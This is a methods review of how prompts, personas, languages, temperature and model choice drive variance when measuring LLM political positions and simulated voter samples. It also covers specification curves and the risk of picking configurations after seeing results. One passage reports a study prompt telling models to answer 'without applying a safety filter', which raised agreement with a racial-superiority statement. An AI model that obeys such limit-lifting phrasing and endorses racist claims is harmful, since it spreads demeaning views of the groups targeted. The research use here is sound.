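The share of variance attributed to a source also depends on how widely the researcher varied that source. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) collected 63,700 answers from seven models, each tested with 12 political personas and with no persona. The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social one, while the model explained less than 3% on either. An earlier study of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues, which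 Bućan and colleagues cite, found that the model explained more than 90%. The two results are compatible because Sakhawat and colleagues varied the wording and kept the persona the same, whereas Bućan and colleagues kept the wording the same and varied the persona, including some as extreme as a revolutionary leftist.

Suppose the personas contribute a variance of 9 and the models a variance of 1, giving the personas a 90% share. If the researcher replaces them with milder personas that are a third as far apart, the personas' variance falls to 1 and their share to 50%, even though the models differ as much as before. Percentages of variance are therefore hard to compare between studies. Reporting each component in points on the political scale is more useful, provided the report also lists the values the researcher tried.

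### Eight models under 300 configurations

*Navigating the digital spectrum* is the most thorough attempt so far to separate the sources of variability in Political Compass Test results. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. They varied the language, the introductory text, the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the answer labels and the option order. They also tested each model without a persona and with each of five political personas, and at three levels of numerical precision.

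The prompt choices alone allow 134,400 combinations in the persona conditions. Debevc and colleagues used 300 for each model, precision and persona condition, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the values of every factor. With four languages and four instructions, for example, a sample of four from the 16 combinations would include each language and each instruction exactly once. A simple random sample of four would often miss a language. In the study, each set of 300 included each of the 14 languages about 21 times and each of the five instructions about 60 times.

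The method efficiently estimates the average effect of a language or an instruction. It is weaker for interactions, because each of the 70 pairs of language and instruction appeared only about four times. Debevc and colleagues accept that their design can't identify every interaction.

They read the answer probabilities and converted them into an expected position for each configuration, using their reconstruction of the scoring rule. This let them apply the law of total variance directly. The variance within configurations comes from the model's spread of probability over the four options. They split the variance between configurations into the effects of the factors they had varied and a remainder.

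Language was one of the largest factors, often moving a position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to 10. A shift of that size wouldn't move a model such as Gemma 3 12B, which scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, to the other side of zero, but it could easily reverse the order of two models half a point apart. If the effects of language have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, a study in one language has a typical error of that size from language alone, and averaging over 14 languages would reduce it to about 0.17.

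The shifts don't appear to reflect national political cultures. Across the tested languages, a left-libertarian persona stayed nearer the left-libertarian area than the authoritarian-right one. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German did, so the shifts weren't simply larger in languages with less training text. Debevc and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and to how models handle words in different languages, although their design varied the language but not the country.

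Instructions, answer labels, option order and persona wording also had noticeable effects. Numerical precision had the smallest effect in the larger models. Almost all of these effects were statistically significant, but even a trivial effect would be with 5,400 configurations per model, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values.

### What greedy decoding does to the uncertainty

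Debevc and colleagues also recalculated the results at temperatures from 0 to 2 for the four largest models. The total spread stayed roughly the same, but more of it came from how the model divided probability among the options at high temperatures, and from small differences between prompts at low temperatures. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of 0, therefore left about as much uncertainty but made the answers more sensitive to wording.

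A single yes-or-no item shows why. Suppose the probability of "agree" is 45% under one instruction and 55% under another.

| | Variance within instructions | Variance between instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With sampling, the answers vary from run to run and the instruction hardly matters, whereas with greedy decoding the model always disagrees under one instruction and always agrees under the other. A researcher who tried only one instruction with greedy decoding would get the same answer every time and not see that a nearly equivalent instruction reverses it. The total variability is the same under both decoding methods because the average probability of agreeing stays at 50%. When greedy decoding changes that average, the total changes too.

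Temperature had a strong effect on Qwen's results but little effect on Gemma's, which suggests that the Gemma models already put most of their probability on one option. Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1 as a balance. One reason to hesitate over this recommendation is that the differences between personas, which they treat as the signal, were larger at lower temperatures. Researchers who report both parts of the variance don't need to find a single best temperature.

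Less variation also doesn't necessarily mean a better measurement, because the positions can shift at the same time. In a separate English test where models wrote a free-text answer and then classified it, Debevc and colleagues ran the Qwen models with and without an explicit reasoning stage. With reasoning, the positions covered a smaller area of the map in all 24 matched comparisons, typically about half the size, but they also moved left by an average of 0.33 points on the economic axis. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

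### Specification curves

A specification curve shows which configurations gave which results, whereas variance components only summarise the spread in a few numbers. The researcher lists every defensible combination of choices, runs them all, sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. A grid below the curve has a row for each choice, and the marks in each column show which choices produced the result above it. If all the marks for one wording are at the left end, that wording produces low results.

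The method comes from ordinary data analysis, where researchers can reach different conclusions from the same dataset. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to produce 4,392 analyses of a single question about immigration and support for welfare. The analyses drew on seven sets of choices, including the statistical method, the countries and the survey years. When language models supply the data, researchers also make choices before the analysis, starting with the prompt.

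Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), applied specification curves to simulated American voters. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of example answers in the prompt. The full grid had 2,592 cells and covered six models. The study used 600 specifications on three items from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

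The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two items and in 83% on the third. All three figures were above the threshold for a chance result, which was about 49%. Still, a researcher who picked one specification at random for the third item would have had about a one-in-six chance of not finding the expected difference.

The model was the most influential choice on two of the three items. On gun control, the framing of the question mattered most, explaining 16% of the variance, while the model explained 6.5% and each of the other four choices explained less. Together, the six choices can't have explained more than about 49% of the variance on gun control (16% plus five times 6.5%), which leaves at least half to combinations of choices and other causes. A researcher therefore can't predict the result of a new specification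 just by adding up the separate effects.

The size of the gap was much less accurate than its direction. On the items that Crainic and colleagues considered well-posed, the simulated partisan gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times the real ones, and the intervals excluded 1. Other simulated samples also exaggerate party differences. Nearly every result on a curve can therefore have the right sign even when the estimated gaps are too large.

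The share of specifications that agree depends on which ones the researcher included, so it isn't a probability. Suppose one framing gives the expected direction in every specification and another in 66% of them, for an average of 83%. Adding a near-copy of the first framing raises the average to 89% but provides almost no new evidence. The specifications also share models and items, so 600 of them contain far less information than 600 independent studies.

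### Picking a configuration after seeing the results

Researchers who try many configurations may be tempted to keep the one that works best. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much freedom they have to do this. The main test used 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one about belief in a just world and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins simulated all 85 people under 252 configurations, which differed in model, temperature or reasoning effort, demographic detail and the number of questions per prompt.

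The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One GPT-3.5 configuration came very close, with 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5 with nothing else changed. Cummins ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences are due to chance. But the configurations with a temperature of zero covered the same range, which suggests that random sampling wasn't the main cause. Some of the extreme values may come from configurations with little demographic information, where the simulated people are nearly identical and the correlation depends on a few stray answers.

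No configuration was best overall, because those that did well on one measure often did badly on another. For example, configurations that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales.

Cummins then returned to part of the original study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 filled in missing answers for respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies. Argyle and colleagues had measured how strongly each pair of variables was related among real and simulated people, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two patterns. Cummins tried 66 alternative configurations on 500 of the respondents. Thirteen produced too few usable answers, partly because of refusals to guess someone's gender, age or race. The other 53 gave correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The lowest and highest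 results would have supported very different conclusions about whether simulated samples work.

The best configuration in this test used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with full information about each person. This combination had ranked in the bottom third in the test with the psychological scales, so success with one set of questions did not predict success with the other.

Trying many configurations also makes the best one look better than it is, because it ranks first partly by luck. Audits of a model's own lean have the same problem. In the budget example, the standard deviation across prompts is 0.2 points. A researcher who tries 20 prompts and reports only the furthest left result will, on average, place the model nearly 0.4 points to the left of the average across prompts.

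One remedy is to choose the configuration using part of the human data and test it on the rest, which Cummins did with both datasets. On the psychological scales, the chosen configuration was 0.003 away from the human correlation in the half used to choose it, but 0.381 away in the other half. On the election data, its match to the human data fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Each half had about 42 people for the scales and 250 for the election data, so the method seems to need a fairly large human sample. Cummins also advises researchers to decide in advance what the simulated sample is for, how they will judge it and which configurations they will include in the curve.

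### Undefined sets of prompts

The formula for the standard error assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a defined set. They rarely are, because no list of all reasonable prompts exists and researchers write the ones they happen to think of. The prompt component therefore describes variation among the kinds of prompts that similar researchers would write.

A single unusual prompt can greatly change the estimate of how much variability is due to prompts. Messing left out one MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter, so many of the model's answers were cut off before they reached a choice. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Debevc and colleagues kept an introduction that told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the free-text test without a persona, this introduction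 raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-option scale. It is a matter of judgment whether adding the introduction rewords the question or makes it a different one, and the published uncertainty depends on that judgment.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory, Kishore (2026) recommends using six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed are equivalent. Wordings that change the task inflate the variance attributed to wording, while near-identical ones make it too small. For a claim about everyday use, researchers would do better to draw prompts from real conversations, as Röttger and colleagues did for IssueBench, because those prompts at least come from a population that researchers can describe.

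### Too few items or prompts

A variance estimated from a few values is very uncertain. If item effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the item variance runs from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate with three items, and from about 0.7 to 1.5 times with 60. The three items that Crainic and colleagues used can show that sensitivity to framing differs between topics, but not how much it varies across American politics. They treat the items as fixed and report each one separately, which is the safer choice.

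Differences between items can also be the largest source of variability. Fu and colleagues had models play political roles in one part of their study. The role, the user's group and the user's opinion left 58% to 66% of the variance unexplained, which the researchers attribute to differences between the news items. The interactions accounted for no more than 4.2% each. With so much variation between items, a precise estimate for three of them does little to predict the result for a fourth.

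Prompts raise the same difficulty. Kishore's worked example uses simulated data with four prompts, and it estimates the prompt component at 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Researchers with so few prompts should publish the component's interval or recalculate the final standard error using a value near the interval's upper end.

### Errors that all configurations share

Averaging over configurations reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose every prompt overstates a simulated partisan gap by 0.10, and the design with 20 prompts and 300 items has a standard error of 0.054. The typical error is √(0.10² + 0.054²), or 0.114. Using four times as many prompts and four times as many items would halve the standard error, but the typical error would still be 0.104. The calculated interval would be half as wide but still centred, on average, 0.10 too high.

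Adding models may not help, because models can share errors too. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the pupils had learned. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the measured error, and combining the models' ratings worsened their match with learning. Classroom ratings differ greatly from political surveys, but the exaggerated partisan gaps in simulated samples also appear across many models and prompts.

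The spread between configurations can't show the effect of anything the researcher keeps constant. If all 300 configurations leave out who is asking, their spread doesn't show how the model answers a declared Republican, and the standard error can't include that variation. In a simulated sample, a comparison with people's answers can reveal a shared error. For a model's own lean, the researcher has to vary the constant condition, for example by adding askers from both parties, and see whether the average changes.
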